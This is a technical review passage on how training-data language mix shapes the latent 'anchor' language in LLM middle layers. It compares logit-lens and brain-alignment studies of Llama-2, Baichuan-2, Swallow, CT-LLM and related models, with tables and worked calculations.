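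Training data with equal shares of each language is a better test of whether English has an advantage of its own, as long as the English in code is counted. If English still has an advantage, changing the tokenizer can show whether the vocabulary is responsible.

The no-language view is harder to test this way because the lens reading could change with the training mix even if the view is correct. Evidence against it would show that middle-layer states contain a component specific to the dominant language and that later layers depend on that component.

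The choice of probe affects the answers to all the other questions. If Chinese replaces English under the logit lens but not under a probe that ignores the unembedding matrix, the training mix may have changed that matrix and left the middle layers mostly unchanged.

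## Whether the anchor changes when Chinese leads the corpus

Chinese is the obvious language for testing whether the anchor changes, because several developers have trained large models from scratch on a lot of Chinese text, and Chinese characters are easy to distinguish from English words with a probe.

Wu and colleagues compared four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They describe Llama-2 and Llama-3 as English-dominant, BLOOM as multilingual, and Baichuan-2 as Chinese-dominant. The pattern flipped in Baichuan-2, where English text passed through middle-layer states closer to Chinese. This is the best-known evidence for the frequency view's first prediction.

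### From token probabilities to language probabilities

The researchers first used their 5,260 translated sentence pairs to check whether each model had a shared space. Models tend to switch back to their dominant language after finishing a sentence, so the researchers added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence and took the hidden state at the last token. In all four models, the hidden states of translations were more similar than those of mismatched sentences.

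Wu and colleagues looked for an anchor by giving the models 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese and estimating the language of each hidden state in three steps.

1. They ran the model's tokenizer over mC4, a web corpus sorted by language, and counted how often each token *w* occurs in each language *z*. This gives *p*(*w* | *z*).
2. They used Bayes' rule to turn this around, from how common a token is in a language to how strongly the token indicates that language. They treated all languages as equally likely beforehand, so the rule reduces to dividing by a total:

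$$p(z \mid w) = \frac{p(w \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(w \mid z')}$$

3. They weighted these values by the probabilities from the logit lens:

$$p(z \mid h) = \sum_w p(z \mid w)\; p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

Averaging over all the tokens in the text then gives one set of language probabilities per layer.

Here is a made-up case with three languages and a hidden state that decodes to three tokens.

| Token | Lens probability | Uses per 1,000 tokens (English, French, Chinese) | Language probabilities (English, French, Chinese) |
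|---|---|---|---|
| 花 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| "an" | 0.3 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| "2" | 0.2 | 4, 4, 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

The state is 54% Chinese (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2), about 31% English and about 16% French. 花 counts fully as Chinese even though it is a rare word, because no other language in the example uses it.

Treating languages as equally likely is unrealistic for a model like Llama-2. Wu and colleagues point out that using each language's real share of the training data would only strengthen their results, since ambiguous tokens such as "2" would then count mostly towards the dominant language. The equal weighting is especially useful for Baichuan-2, because it avoids assuming that the model was trained mostly on Chinese.

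The table summarises what they found.

| Model | Middle layers, Chinese text | Middle layers, English text | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-3 | English | English | Language of the text |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese | Language of the text |
| BLOOM | No clear leader | No clear leader | Language of the text |

Llama models with 70 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller ones.

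BLOOM's result fits the prediction that an even mix weakens the anchor. Its shared space may really be neutral, but the lens may also be unable to decode it. Most of the tokens nearest to BLOOM's middle-layer states were symbols with no clear meaning. If a symbol is equally common in every language, the calculation above divides its probability evenly among them, so states that decode to such symbols will show no leading language almost automatically.

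BLOOM is also a weaker model, with an older design and less training text. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the state for an English sentence was closer to a formal description of its meaning than to the same description with two people's names swapped. BLOOM did little better than chance. They suggest that matching meanings in this way may depend on a model's capability, so BLOOM's lack of an anchor might not come from its language mix.

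### What the flip leaves open

There is less evidence for Baichuan-2 than for Llama. Wu and colleagues compared the next word with its translation only in Llama-3. Baichuan-2's middle layers are closer to Chinese tokens in general, but these might be common characters unrelated to the next English word. The steering experiments used only Llama models, so we don't know whether later layers in Baichuan-2 respond to changes made in Chinese.

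The test also covered only two input languages. French or Russian prompts would be more informative, since neither English nor Chinese would then have the advantage of being the input language. Zhong and colleagues chose their input languages to allow this sort of comparison, though mainly for Japanese models.

Baichuan-2 differs from Llama-2 in its vocabulary as well as its training text. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tokenizer with 125,696 tokens, almost four times as many as Llama-2's, trained mostly on the model's own corpus. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in anchor comes from the vocabulary and how much from the training text.

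Baichuan-2's unembedding also differs from Llama-2's in a way that directly affects the lens. Yang and colleagues noticed that the unembedding rows of rare tokens shrank during training, which made training unstable, so they rescaled every row to the same length, a step they call NormHead. A common word can rank first under the lens in Llama-2 because its row is longer, whereas in Baichuan-2 only the row's direction affects the word's score, provided the lens applies the same rescaling as the model.

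The flower example shows how much row length can matter. The row for "flower" was (3, +1) and the row for 花 was (2, −1), so the middle state (1, 0) made "flower" 2.7 times as probable as 花. If both rows are scaled to length one, they become (0.95, 0.32) and (0.89, −0.45), and "flower" is only about 6% more probable. Even if the state were three times as long, to make up for the shorter rows, "flower" would be about 18% more probable.

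NormHead therefore makes the flip a little more convincing, because Chinese tokens couldn't have led merely by having longer rows. It also means the Chinese lead in Baichuan-2 can't be compared in size with the English lead in Llama-2, some of which may come from row length.

The most serious problem is that Baichuan-2's language mix is undisclosed. Yang and colleagues break down its 2.6 trillion tokens by type of text, such as web pages, books and code, but not by language. A Chinese anchor would fit the frequency view, which holds that the most common language in the corpus becomes the anchor, if Chinese made up 60% of the corpus, but it would be evidence against that view if Chinese made up 40% and English 50%.

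Baichuan-2's abilities in English and Chinese don't settle which language anchors its middle layers. In Baichuan's own tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, and 57% on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart. Llama-2 scored 46% on MMLU and 31% on CMMLU. Baichuan-2 was clearly trained on far more Chinese than Llama-2, but it was no worse at English.

### Swapping Llama-2 for Baichuan-2

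Researchers in other areas have used the same two models as a matched pair. Both have 32 layers, about 7 billion parameters and very similar designs. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the vocabularies, the other contents of the corpora and the amount of text all differ, but it is better controlled than most comparisons between commercial models.

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, used Llama-2 and Baichuan-2 to study how language affects the way models interpret images. They connected the chat version of each model to CLIP, an image encoder, and trained the combinations on image descriptions in English, Chinese or both, keeping the images and training recipe the same.

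They then showed the models paintings that English-speaking and Chinese-speaking viewers had reacted to in opposite ways, for instance with awe in one group and fear in the other. They applied the logit lens to the hidden states, kept only tokens with a probability above 40%, matched each token to a common word containing it, and counted the words in each language. The counts below are for models trained on descriptions in a single language.

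| Model and language of the descriptions | Layer 16: English, Chinese | Layer 21: English, Chinese | Layer 26: English, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, English | 4,613, 0 | 44,263, 11 | 75,188, 0 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 6,798, 0 | 27,854, 5 | 46,590, 0 |
| Baichuan-2, English | 111, 0 | 5,782, 120 | 46,871, 1 |
| Baichuan-2, Chinese | 33, 0 | 4,811, 237 | 17,342, 10,140 |

As expected with an English anchor, Llama-2's hidden states decoded almost entirely to English, even after the model had learned to describe images in Chinese. Baichuan-2 produced many more Chinese words, but English words were still more common, and the version trained on English descriptions had almost no Chinese at any layer. This is hard to reconcile with a simple switch to a Chinese anchor, in which hidden states should decode to Chinese before the model outputs English.

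Several differences might explain the conflict. The hidden states here came from paintings, whereas Wu and colleagues used sentences. CLIP learned from captioned images, and if most of those captions were in English, it could have shifted the states towards English before the language model did any processing. The 40% cutoff also discards cases where the lens spreads its probability over many Chinese tokens, while the Bayes method counts all of those tokens. The result still shows that the Chinese lead in Baichuan-2 doesn't extend to every kind of input.

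The choice of language model affected the answers too. Ananthram and colleagues asked in Chinese which emotion each painting evoked. With Llama-2, the model matched English speakers' answers 2.47 times as often as it matched Chinese speakers' answers. With Baichuan-2, the ratio was 1.23. The training text evidently changes which associations a model draws on, though that could happen without a change in the anchor language.

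Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared the pair with brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*: 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. For each language, they fed the text to a model and used its hidden states to predict activity across the brain's language areas. They divided the correlation between predicted and actual activity by the highest correlation they could expect given the noise in the scans. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted the activity as well as the noise allowed.

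| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Llama-2 did best in English and Baichuan-2 in Chinese. Guo and colleagues conclude that English's apparent advantage in earlier brain studies came from the training data, not the language itself.

The tokenizers may explain some of the difference in Chinese, because Llama-2 splits the average Chinese word into 3.8 tokens and Baichuan-2 into 1.6. They can't easily explain the difference in English, where the figures are 1.3 and 1.4. Poor English doesn't seem to be the reason either, given Baichuan-2's MMLU score. The training mix is a plausible reason why Baichuan-2's English states are less like the brain activity of English speakers.

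The French result is harder to explain. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that Baichuan-2 did worst in English, but their results put French slightly lower. If Baichuan-2 was trained on hundreds of billions of English tokens and little French, and its results simply depended on each language's share of the training data, the gap would be much larger than 0.59 for English to 0.54 for French. Each research centre also scanned listeners of a different language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the scanning.

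To include training share in their statistics, the researchers had to assume a figure for Baichuan-2, and chose about 55% Chinese. They repeated one analysis with values from 40% to 70%. This analysis measured how consistently a model's score falls as a language becomes grammatically more distant from the model's main language, after adjusting for training share. The correlation changed little, from −0.31 at 40% to −0.34 at 55% and −0.37 at 70%.

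The check supports their conclusion about grammar, but it can't confirm that Baichuan-2's training data was mostly Chinese. The reversal between the two models was calculated without the 55% figure, so it would look the same whatever the true share was. The measure also addresses the anchor question only indirectly. It shows that Baichuan-2's states for *Chinese* text match Chinese listeners well, but it doesn't test whether the model's states for *English* text lie close to Chinese words.

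### Chinese developers and Chinese text

Developers of models from China have published little evidence that they train mostly on Chinese, so an English anchor in one of these models does not necessarily count against the frequency view. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) collects what the technical reports disclose about language. In several cases, the most recent information comes from an earlier version of the model.

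| Model | Training tokens | Disclosed about language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | Multilingual, with a "significant portion" in English and Chinese |
| Yi-1.5 | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion | Some languages "beyond English and Chinese" |
| InternLM3 | 4 trillion | English and Chinese web pages together made up 86.46% of an earlier version's text |
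| Baichuan-2 | 2.6 trillion | Unclear |

None of these descriptions specifies whether the training data contained more Chinese than English. This information is often missing for other models too, and *MEXA* describes Llama-2 as an exception among leading models.

Outside estimates suggest that English often leads the corpus. For models without published figures, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) assumed for a statistical analysis that English made up about 50% of the training text for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2, and 70% for Yi-1.5. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports an English–Chinese corpus with four English tokens for every Chinese one.

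Wang and colleagues also compared how well six models from Chinese developers and four from Western ones handle up to 21 languages and varieties. The two groups' average scores were very similar across languages, with a correlation of 0.93. The Chinese-developed models were better at Mandarin, but they were also good at French and German and sometimes failed to recognise Kazakh and Uyghur, minority languages in China. The researchers think developers everywhere aim for the same, mostly English, benchmarks and use much of the same training data.

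A model's ability in a language is only a rough guide to that language's share of its training data. The developer's country is also a poor guide. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is one of the six Chinese-developed models, but DeepSeek made it by further training a Llama model, so its pretraining text was Meta's.

The random-text method in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* can give better estimates without the developers' help. It takes 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens from each model and uses a classifier to identify the language of each. The researchers checked the method on Llama-2 by comparing its ranking of languages with the one Meta published. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.80 for the 13-billion one, and around 0.6 for fine-tuned versions.

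This method ranks languages much better than it estimates their exact shares, but for Baichuan-2 the ranking matters most. If the base model generated mostly Chinese text without a prompt, that would be good evidence that Wu and colleagues were right to call it Chinese-dominant.

### Conflicting results for Qwen

Results differ between versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Getting More from Less* reports that Qwen1.5 showed no English output in its middle layers, but Qian and Scherrer found an English default in Qwen3.5.

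The researchers give the Qwen1.5 result in a single sentence. They used Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4 and 14 billion parameters in their main experiments, but their logit-lens charts cover only Mistral-7B, where they did find English. They don't report which language, if any, appeared instead of English in Qwen1.5. If Japanese prompts had passed through Chinese, that would have supported a change of anchor from English to Chinese, but if no language appeared, Qwen1.5 would look more like BLOOM.

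*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) adds an intermediate case. It applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 while the model worked on science, mathematics and programming problems. Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that the researchers could only count English tokens against all others. When they inspected the tokens, they saw many Chinese ones. They present this as suggestive and did not measure how often Chinese led.

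These findings might all be correct. Alibaba may have changed the language mix between versions, and the studies looked for different things, so a model could show plenty of Chinese tokens and still favour English at a particular point in a translation. Qwen may also be close to balanced, since Qwen2.5's scores in the brain study were nearly level, at 0.80 for English and 0.84 for Chinese, unlike Baichuan-2's.

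Newer Qwen models could still perform better in English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports that Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in English and 89.6% in Chinese. The gap was wider for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which solved 96.0% and 84.8%. The problems were originally in English, though, and translation may have made the Chinese versions slightly harder.

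An English anchor in Qwen3.5 would be evidence against the frequency view only if the model's training corpus contained more Chinese than English. Without published figures for the amount of each language, neither the Qwen1.5 result nor the Qwen3.5 result is much evidence of how a language's share of the corpus affects the anchor.

### A model with a known Chinese majority

The language mix is known for at least one model, the 2-billion-parameter CT-LLM. In *Chinese Tiny LLM*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained it from scratch on a corpus they documented in detail.

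| Text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 840 billion | 67% |
| English | 315 billion | 25% |
| Code | 99 billion | 8% |

About 110 billion of these tokens are repeats, mostly of English text, so the amount of distinct English is even smaller. Even if we count all the code as English, Chinese leads by two to one. Du and colleagues considered this unusual. Seven months after Baichuan released Baichuan-2, they wrote that it was still uncertain whether any existing model used Chinese as its main language.

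None of the lens studies above tested CT-LLM, but testing it would remove the main doubt about the flip. CT-LLM uses Baichuan's tokenizer, with the same 125,696 tokens as Baichuan-2, so if the two models gave different readings, the difference couldn't come from their vocabularies.

A test on CT-LLM would need some care because the model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so in the first few layers the lens may just return the input token. The model is also fairly weak, scoring 37% on MMLU and 36% on CMMLU. If the test found no clear anchor, the cause could be limited ability, as it might be in BLOOM.

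The earlier distance calculation, which ran from −1 for Chinese to +1 for English, gives a rough prediction for CT-LLM. English makes up 27% of the model's training text excluding code, which puts the best position for the middle layers at −0.45. Counting all the code as English moves it to −0.34. Either way, the middle layers should be closer to Chinese. If they were closer to English, the amount of text could not be the reason.

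## Whether continued pretraining on a new language moves the anchor

CT-LLM was trained mostly on Chinese from the start. Researchers can also test the frequency view through continued pretraining, by comparing the same layers before and after adding a known amount of text in another language. This may also show whether recent text affects the anchor more than older text.

### Two predictions for Swallow

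Swallow, a Japanese model built from Llama-2, is the best-documented case. In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) continued Llama-2's pretraining on text that was one-tenth English, drawn equally from web pages and scientific papers. They included the English to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew, a technique called replay.

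The table adds all the new text to what Llama-2 had already read, in billions of tokens.

| Text | English | Japanese | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2's pretraining | 1,794 | 2 | 204 | 2,000 |
| Added for Swallow | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Both phases | 1,804 | 92 | 204 | 2,100 |
| Share of both phases | 85.9% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 100% |

These figures understate the amount of Japanese text, because Swallow's tokenizer has extra Japanese vocabulary and uses 56.2% fewer tokens than Llama-2's for the same passage. Llama-2's tokenizer would have split the added Japanese into about 205 billion tokens (90 billion divided by 0.438). By that count, Japanese makes up 9.4% of all the text Swallow was trained on, and English 81.4%.

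A language's lifetime share is its share of all the text a model was trained on, and its final-stage share is its share of the text from the last training phase. For Swallow, English leads Japanese by almost twenty to one on lifetime share, or nearly nine to one after the vocabulary adjustment, but Japanese leads by nine to one on final-stage share.

The earlier distance calculation turns these shares into positions for the middle layers. With English words at +1 and Japanese words at −1, the best position is again 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the English share of the combined English and Japanese text.

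| What counts | *s* | Best position |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime share | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Lifetime share, adjusted for vocabulary | 0.90 | +0.79 |
| Final-stage share | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The truth could lie in between. Suppose each token from the last phase counts as much as *k* older tokens. English and Japanese are then level when

$$1794 + 10k = 2 + 90k,$$

which gives *k* = 22.4, or about 9 with the vocabulary adjustment. If English still leads in Swallow's middle layers, recent text may have extra weight, but not that much. With no extra weight at all, it would take about 2.2 trillion tokens of the same mixture to bring the two languages level.

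### Continued-pretrained and balanced models in four languages

Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2 with one continued-pretrained model and one balanced model for each of four languages.

| Language | Continued-pretrained model | Built from | Added text | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow-13B | Llama-2 | 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3-13B |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2-13B | Llama-2 | 100% Chinese | Baichuan2-13B |
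| French | Claire-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 100% French | Lucie-7B |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic-Base-7B | Llama-2 | 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais-family-6.7B |

ChineseLLaMA2 and Claire are especially useful here because the last phase of their training included no English. If only that phase mattered, English should have disappeared from their middle layers.

The researchers started from a database of Japanese and Chinese vocabulary and chose words that have the same meaning but different characters in the two languages. GPT-4 translated these into the other languages, and the researchers corrected mistakes in the English and French. This left 166 sets of matching words.

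For the cloze task, GPT-4 wrote a description of each word, such as "the art of sound that can be heard" for "music". Each model completed the descriptions in its specialised language, and the researchers used the logit lens to compare that language with English.

Llama-2 used English in its intermediate layers for all four languages, as earlier work had also found. In the continued-pretrained models, the specialised language appeared in early layers, but most still relied mainly on English. Zhong and colleagues do not say which ones were exceptions. The balanced models mostly used their specialised language from the early layers on, with little English.

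Lucie, the balanced French model, sometimes gave English words a higher probability than French ones. The researchers think this is because some of the English answers are also French words, so the result may be weak evidence about Lucie's middle layers.

These results are closer to the lifetime prediction than to the final-stage one. Continued pretraining made Japanese visible in Swallow, but Japanese did not simply replace English.

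The earlier Japanese study by Zhong and colleagues allows a rough check on whether the amount of Japanese training data could explain the difference between Swallow and a balanced model. Swallow was trained on 92 billion Japanese tokens and LLM-jp-v2.0 on 150 billion, half of its total. That gap is fairly small and might vanish if both used the same tokenizer, but Swallow was trained on twelve times as much English. When the models completed Japanese descriptions or repeated Japanese words, English remained prominent in Swallow's middle layers but was almost absent from LLM-jp's.

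So Swallow's initial training on English still seems to matter, perhaps because there was so much of it or because it came first. Order could matter because it may be easier for training to attach Japanese to an existing English-leaning shared space than to build a new one, regardless of the total amount of text in each language. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same text in different orders.

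Swallow's new vocabulary may also make Japanese easier for the lens to detect, even if the middle layers have hardly moved.

### Prompts in neither English nor Japanese

Prompts in a third language are a better test of the anchor language than Japanese prompts. In the 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues gave the three models French and Chinese prompts and tracked the probability of the English and Japanese answers across the layers.

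| Model | French and Chinese tasks, middle layers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English, with almost no Japanese |
| Swallow | English ahead, with noticeable Japanese |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | English ahead for French answers, Japanese ahead for Chinese answers |

English still seems to anchor Swallow's middle layers, but Japanese now competes with it even on tasks that don't involve Japanese. The French tasks are more convincing evidence of this than the Chinese ones, because Chinese and Japanese share many characters. LLM-jp has no single anchor by this test, since the leading language depends on the language of the answer.

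The 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues covered every combination of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target, including same-language pairs, where the task is repetition instead of translation. It found that the latent language depends on both the source and the target. A target more similar to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in later middle layers, and a source more similar to Japanese raised it in earlier middle layers.

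In the balanced models, this could produce a "probabilistic cascade", in which the probability of a language similar to the source peaks first, then that of one similar to the target, and finally that of the target itself. Swallow instead mixed English and Japanese throughout. When the models translated French "préparation" into Chinese, for example, the lens showed the beginning of "preparation" in Llama-2, Japanese 準備 in LLM-jp-3, and both in Swallow.

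ChineseLLaMA2 showed the same kind of mixture as Swallow, with Chinese in place of Japanese, so further training on only Chinese text didn't remove English. French had a low probability in Claire's middle layers for every combination of languages, although all of Claire's added text was French. French had a higher probability in Lucie.

One result for Swallow doesn't fit the similarity pattern. In the 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues found more Japanese when Swallow translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese, although Japanese is much closer to Chinese than to French. They suggest that Swallow's corpus might contain French–Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

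They also examined how Swallow shifts from English to Japanese in its later layers. They took 30 English–Japanese word pairs in which both words were single tokens, subtracted the hidden state after layer 26 from the one after layer 40, the last layer, and averaged the differences. At layer 26, the leading token was usually English, but adding the average difference made the leading token Japanese. Most of the change was in a few of the 5,120 dimensions.

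This resembles the shift in the flower example. It also suggests how a model could learn to write good Japanese without moving its anchor. Continued pretraining could leave the English-leaning middle layers mostly in place and train the last layers to shift reliably into Japanese.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The English and French word lists overlap, which the researchers say may inflate English in the French models.
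- They could not verify GPT-4's Arabic translations, or tell whether the words were the usual ones in Arabic-speaking regions. This may explain why Arabic answers had low probabilities.
- The two models for each language differ in more than their training history. Claire started from Mistral, for example, and the balanced models all have their own tokenizers.
- The researchers report the language mix of each added corpus in the 2025 study, but not its size. Claire might show little French simply because it read too little.

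The plain lens may also overestimate how much English remains. Bayazit and colleagues tested it against a probe that compares hidden states directly, and the results differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, a group that may well include Swallow.

### Questions about "our country"

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as its official language or highest mountain. To get two reference answers for each question, they first named the country, asking about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, for instance. They then replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked how the probabilities of the two answers changed from layer to layer.

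When the question was in English, all three models in the Japanese comparison favoured the American answer. When it was in Japanese, Llama-2 still favoured the American answer in most middle layers and switched to the Japanese one only near the end, if at all. For example, when asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 reached "Japanese" in much earlier layers. There were similar differences in the other languages.

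American answers sometimes appeared in Llama-2's middle layers even when the prompt named Japan. In the 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues asked the models in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan. The lens showed "September" or "nine" in Llama-2's middle layers before the correct answer, April, appeared. In Swallow, "nine" appeared at only one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all.

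Swallow looks more like the balanced model here than on the cloze task, but these questions test language and knowledge together. The American reference answer is in English and the Japanese one is in Japanese, so a higher probability for the Japanese answer could mean that the model has moved towards Japanese words or that it knows more about Japan. The question set is also small and uses one country for each language, so Saudi Arabia represents all Arabic-speaking countries.

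Other evidence suggests that knowledge explains much of the change. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* compared models given continued pretraining in Japanese with models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start. It measured the compute used on Japanese text as the number of parameters times the number of Japanese tokens, based on estimated language shares. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose roughly with the logarithm of this compute, whether the Japanese text was included from the start or added in continued pretraining.

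Japanese text seen late in training thus had no obvious advantage over Japanese text seen early. The fit was loose, explaining 57% of the variation between models. Still, cultural knowledge may depend on the total amount of Japanese in a model's training data, while the anchor depends on the amount of Japanese relative to English. If so, training on 90 billion Japanese tokens could greatly improve the model's answers to cultural questions and leave the anchor English.

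### Following the anchor during training

The *OpenSeal* checkpoints show when such changes happen. *OpenSeal* started with OLMo 2, an almost entirely English model trained on four trillion tokens, and added 34.7 billion tokens aimed at ten Asian languages, including Chinese. The added tokens made up less than 1% of the combined total.

They trained two versions:

- The multilingual version read ordinary text in each of the ten languages.
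- The parallel-only version read English sentences paired with their translations into those languages.

English replay made up a quarter of the tokens in both cases.

On the Chinese cloze task, neither language had a meaningful probability below layer 20 of 32, and English had only a weak, unstable lead at layer 20. At layer 24, English led throughout training. Most of the change came around layer 30, where Chinese overtook English early and abruptly in the multilingual version but only late in the parallel-only version. English also remained more probable in the parallel-only version than in the multilingual one, especially at layers 30 and 31.

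This fits the idea that continued pretraining mainly changes how a model maps from its shared space to its output. The layer that had favoured English still did, while the layers just before the output switched to Chinese sooner. But 34.7 billion tokens may be too few to shift the middle layers, and a Chinese cloze task alone can't show what happens with other languages.

*OpenSeal* interprets the extra English in the parallel-only version as a possible sign of stronger transfer between languages. There is a simpler explanation, because half of every translation pair is English. The paired text contained 8.8 billion English tokens and 17.2 billion in the other languages. With about 8.7 billion tokens of English replay, this gives

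$$\frac{8.8 + 8.7}{34.7} \approx 50\%$$

The two versions had different shares of English in their training data, with about 25% in the multilingual version. They had nearly the same amount of Chinese: the parallel-only version was trained on 2.5 billion Chinese tokens, and the multilingual version on about 2.6 billion if its ten languages had equal shares. The difference in their results could therefore come from the amount of English, the pairing of sentences, or both.

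If the amount of English caused the difference between the two versions, then English's share of the final training stage has some effect. Its share of all training data can't explain the difference, since it was above 99% for both versions. But the difference appeared mostly near the output, where it is better evidence about the switch to Chinese than about the anchor.

The researchers had already trained a model that could be used to separate the two explanations. Its training data kept the English sentences from the paired text but replaced their translations with unrelated text in the same languages, so its English share was about the same as the parallel-only version's. They used it to show that translation suffered without true pairs, with the average score falling from 31.1 to 22.0 out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English. But they published lens readings only for the other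 two versions.

### Forgetting English and keeping some in the mix

English might persist in these models because replay keeps it there. In the clone experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, a model almost completely forgot a language it had stopped seeing. Swallow, which kept 10% English, lost far less. Fujii and colleagues report these average scores, out of 100:

| Size | Japanese tasks, Llama-2 | Japanese tasks, Swallow | English tasks, Llama-2 | English tasks, Swallow |
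|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.0 | 39.4 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 | 46.3 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 70 billion | 48.3 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 60.4 |

The losses were largest on factual questions. The smallest model's score on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, fell from 62.7 to 48.4. Translation into Japanese improved, while translation into English got slightly worse, even though the models had become better at Japanese. This too suggests that much of the change is in what the model tends to write.

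A newer model lost less of its English performance. Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* reports that continued pretraining raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average Japanese score by 7.3 points and lowered its average English score by 1.3. These scores make it less surprising that an English-leaning shared space would survive, though they can't directly show whether the anchor moved.

Fujii and colleagues chose the 90% mixture because it did slightly better on Japanese tasks than an even split between Japanese and English in a trial with about 20 billion tokens. They compared the two trial models only on Japanese tasks, but the models would also make a good test of the anchor. Japanese made up 90% of the continued pretraining text in one and 50% in the other, but only about 1% and 0.6% of all the text each model was trained on. If their middle layers differed substantially, recent text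 would have to matter much more than older text.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) studied the effect of leaving English out of the training data. They trained Llama-2-7B on Basque alone, on Basque with 20% English, and on Basque with English included only during the first tenth of training.

The evaluation included Basque exam questions and a test with almost no language in it. In that test, the model is given a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest number. It then has to apply the same rule to a new list. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction of Basque text.

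| Version of Llama-2-7B | Basque perplexity | Basque exam score | Pattern test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 23.6 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque and 20% English | 3.4 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque only | 3.6 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| English in the first tenth only | 3.1 | 35.1% | 42.9% |

The Basque-only model learned to predict Basque about as well as the others, but it lost the ability to pick up a pattern from examples. Its score on the pattern test dropped almost to zero in the first few steps and only partly recovered. After 1,000 steps, its parameters had also moved 15 times as far from their starting values as those of the model trained on both Basque and English. They changed more in the first ten steps than the other model's did in all of training.

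Each run added about 10.5 billion tokens to Llama-2's two trillion, so English's lifetime share was about 89% in both. Lifetime share alone would predict the same anchor for both models, yet one model's parameters changed far more than the other's. Elhady and colleagues did not apply the logit lens, so we don't know whether the anchor changed too. Parameters can change a lot without changing which language is closest to the middle layers.

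Their results also suggest some caution about models trained without replay. Prompts in lens studies contain solved examples, so a model that has lost the ability to use examples may give the correct word a low probability in every language. This might contribute to the low French readings in Claire.

The training method may also matter. Some developers use LoRA, which trains small additions to the network's matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Elhady and colleagues found that LoRA moved the model even less than including English did, and they list the work on Chinese LLaMA models among the projects that used LoRA. If ChineseLLaMA2 was one of those models, English may have persisted in it, even though the new text contained no English, because LoRA limited how much training could change the model.

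Leaving out English had a much smaller effect on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was already better at Basque. The Basque-only version scored 54.8% on the exam questions and the version with English scored 55.8%, and their pattern scores differed by less than one point. So a model that already has some ability in the new language may need less English to keep its existing abilities.

### Training a model to reason in Japanese

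The most recent study of this kind adds a third phase, in which a model learns to write out its reasoning in Japanese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compares three related models with 8 billion parameters:

- **Qwen-3**, the starting point, usually reasons in English.
- **Qwen-3-Swallow** is Qwen-3 after continued pretraining on a large amount of Japanese. Its developers then trained it to follow instructions and reason in English.
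- **CAT-Thinking** is Qwen-3-Swallow after further training to reason in Japanese.

The researcher made CAT-Thinking by first training the model on translated reasoning examples, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers and for reasoning in Japanese. The table shows how often each model's written reasoning contained hiragana, a script used in Japanese but not in Chinese.

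| Test | Qwen-3 | Qwen-3-Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions in English | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Science questions in Japanese | 34% | 73% | 100% |
| Programming problems in English | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Programming problems in Japanese | 43% | 61% | 100% |

A single hiragana character was enough to count, so the lower figures probably include reasoning that was only partly Japanese.

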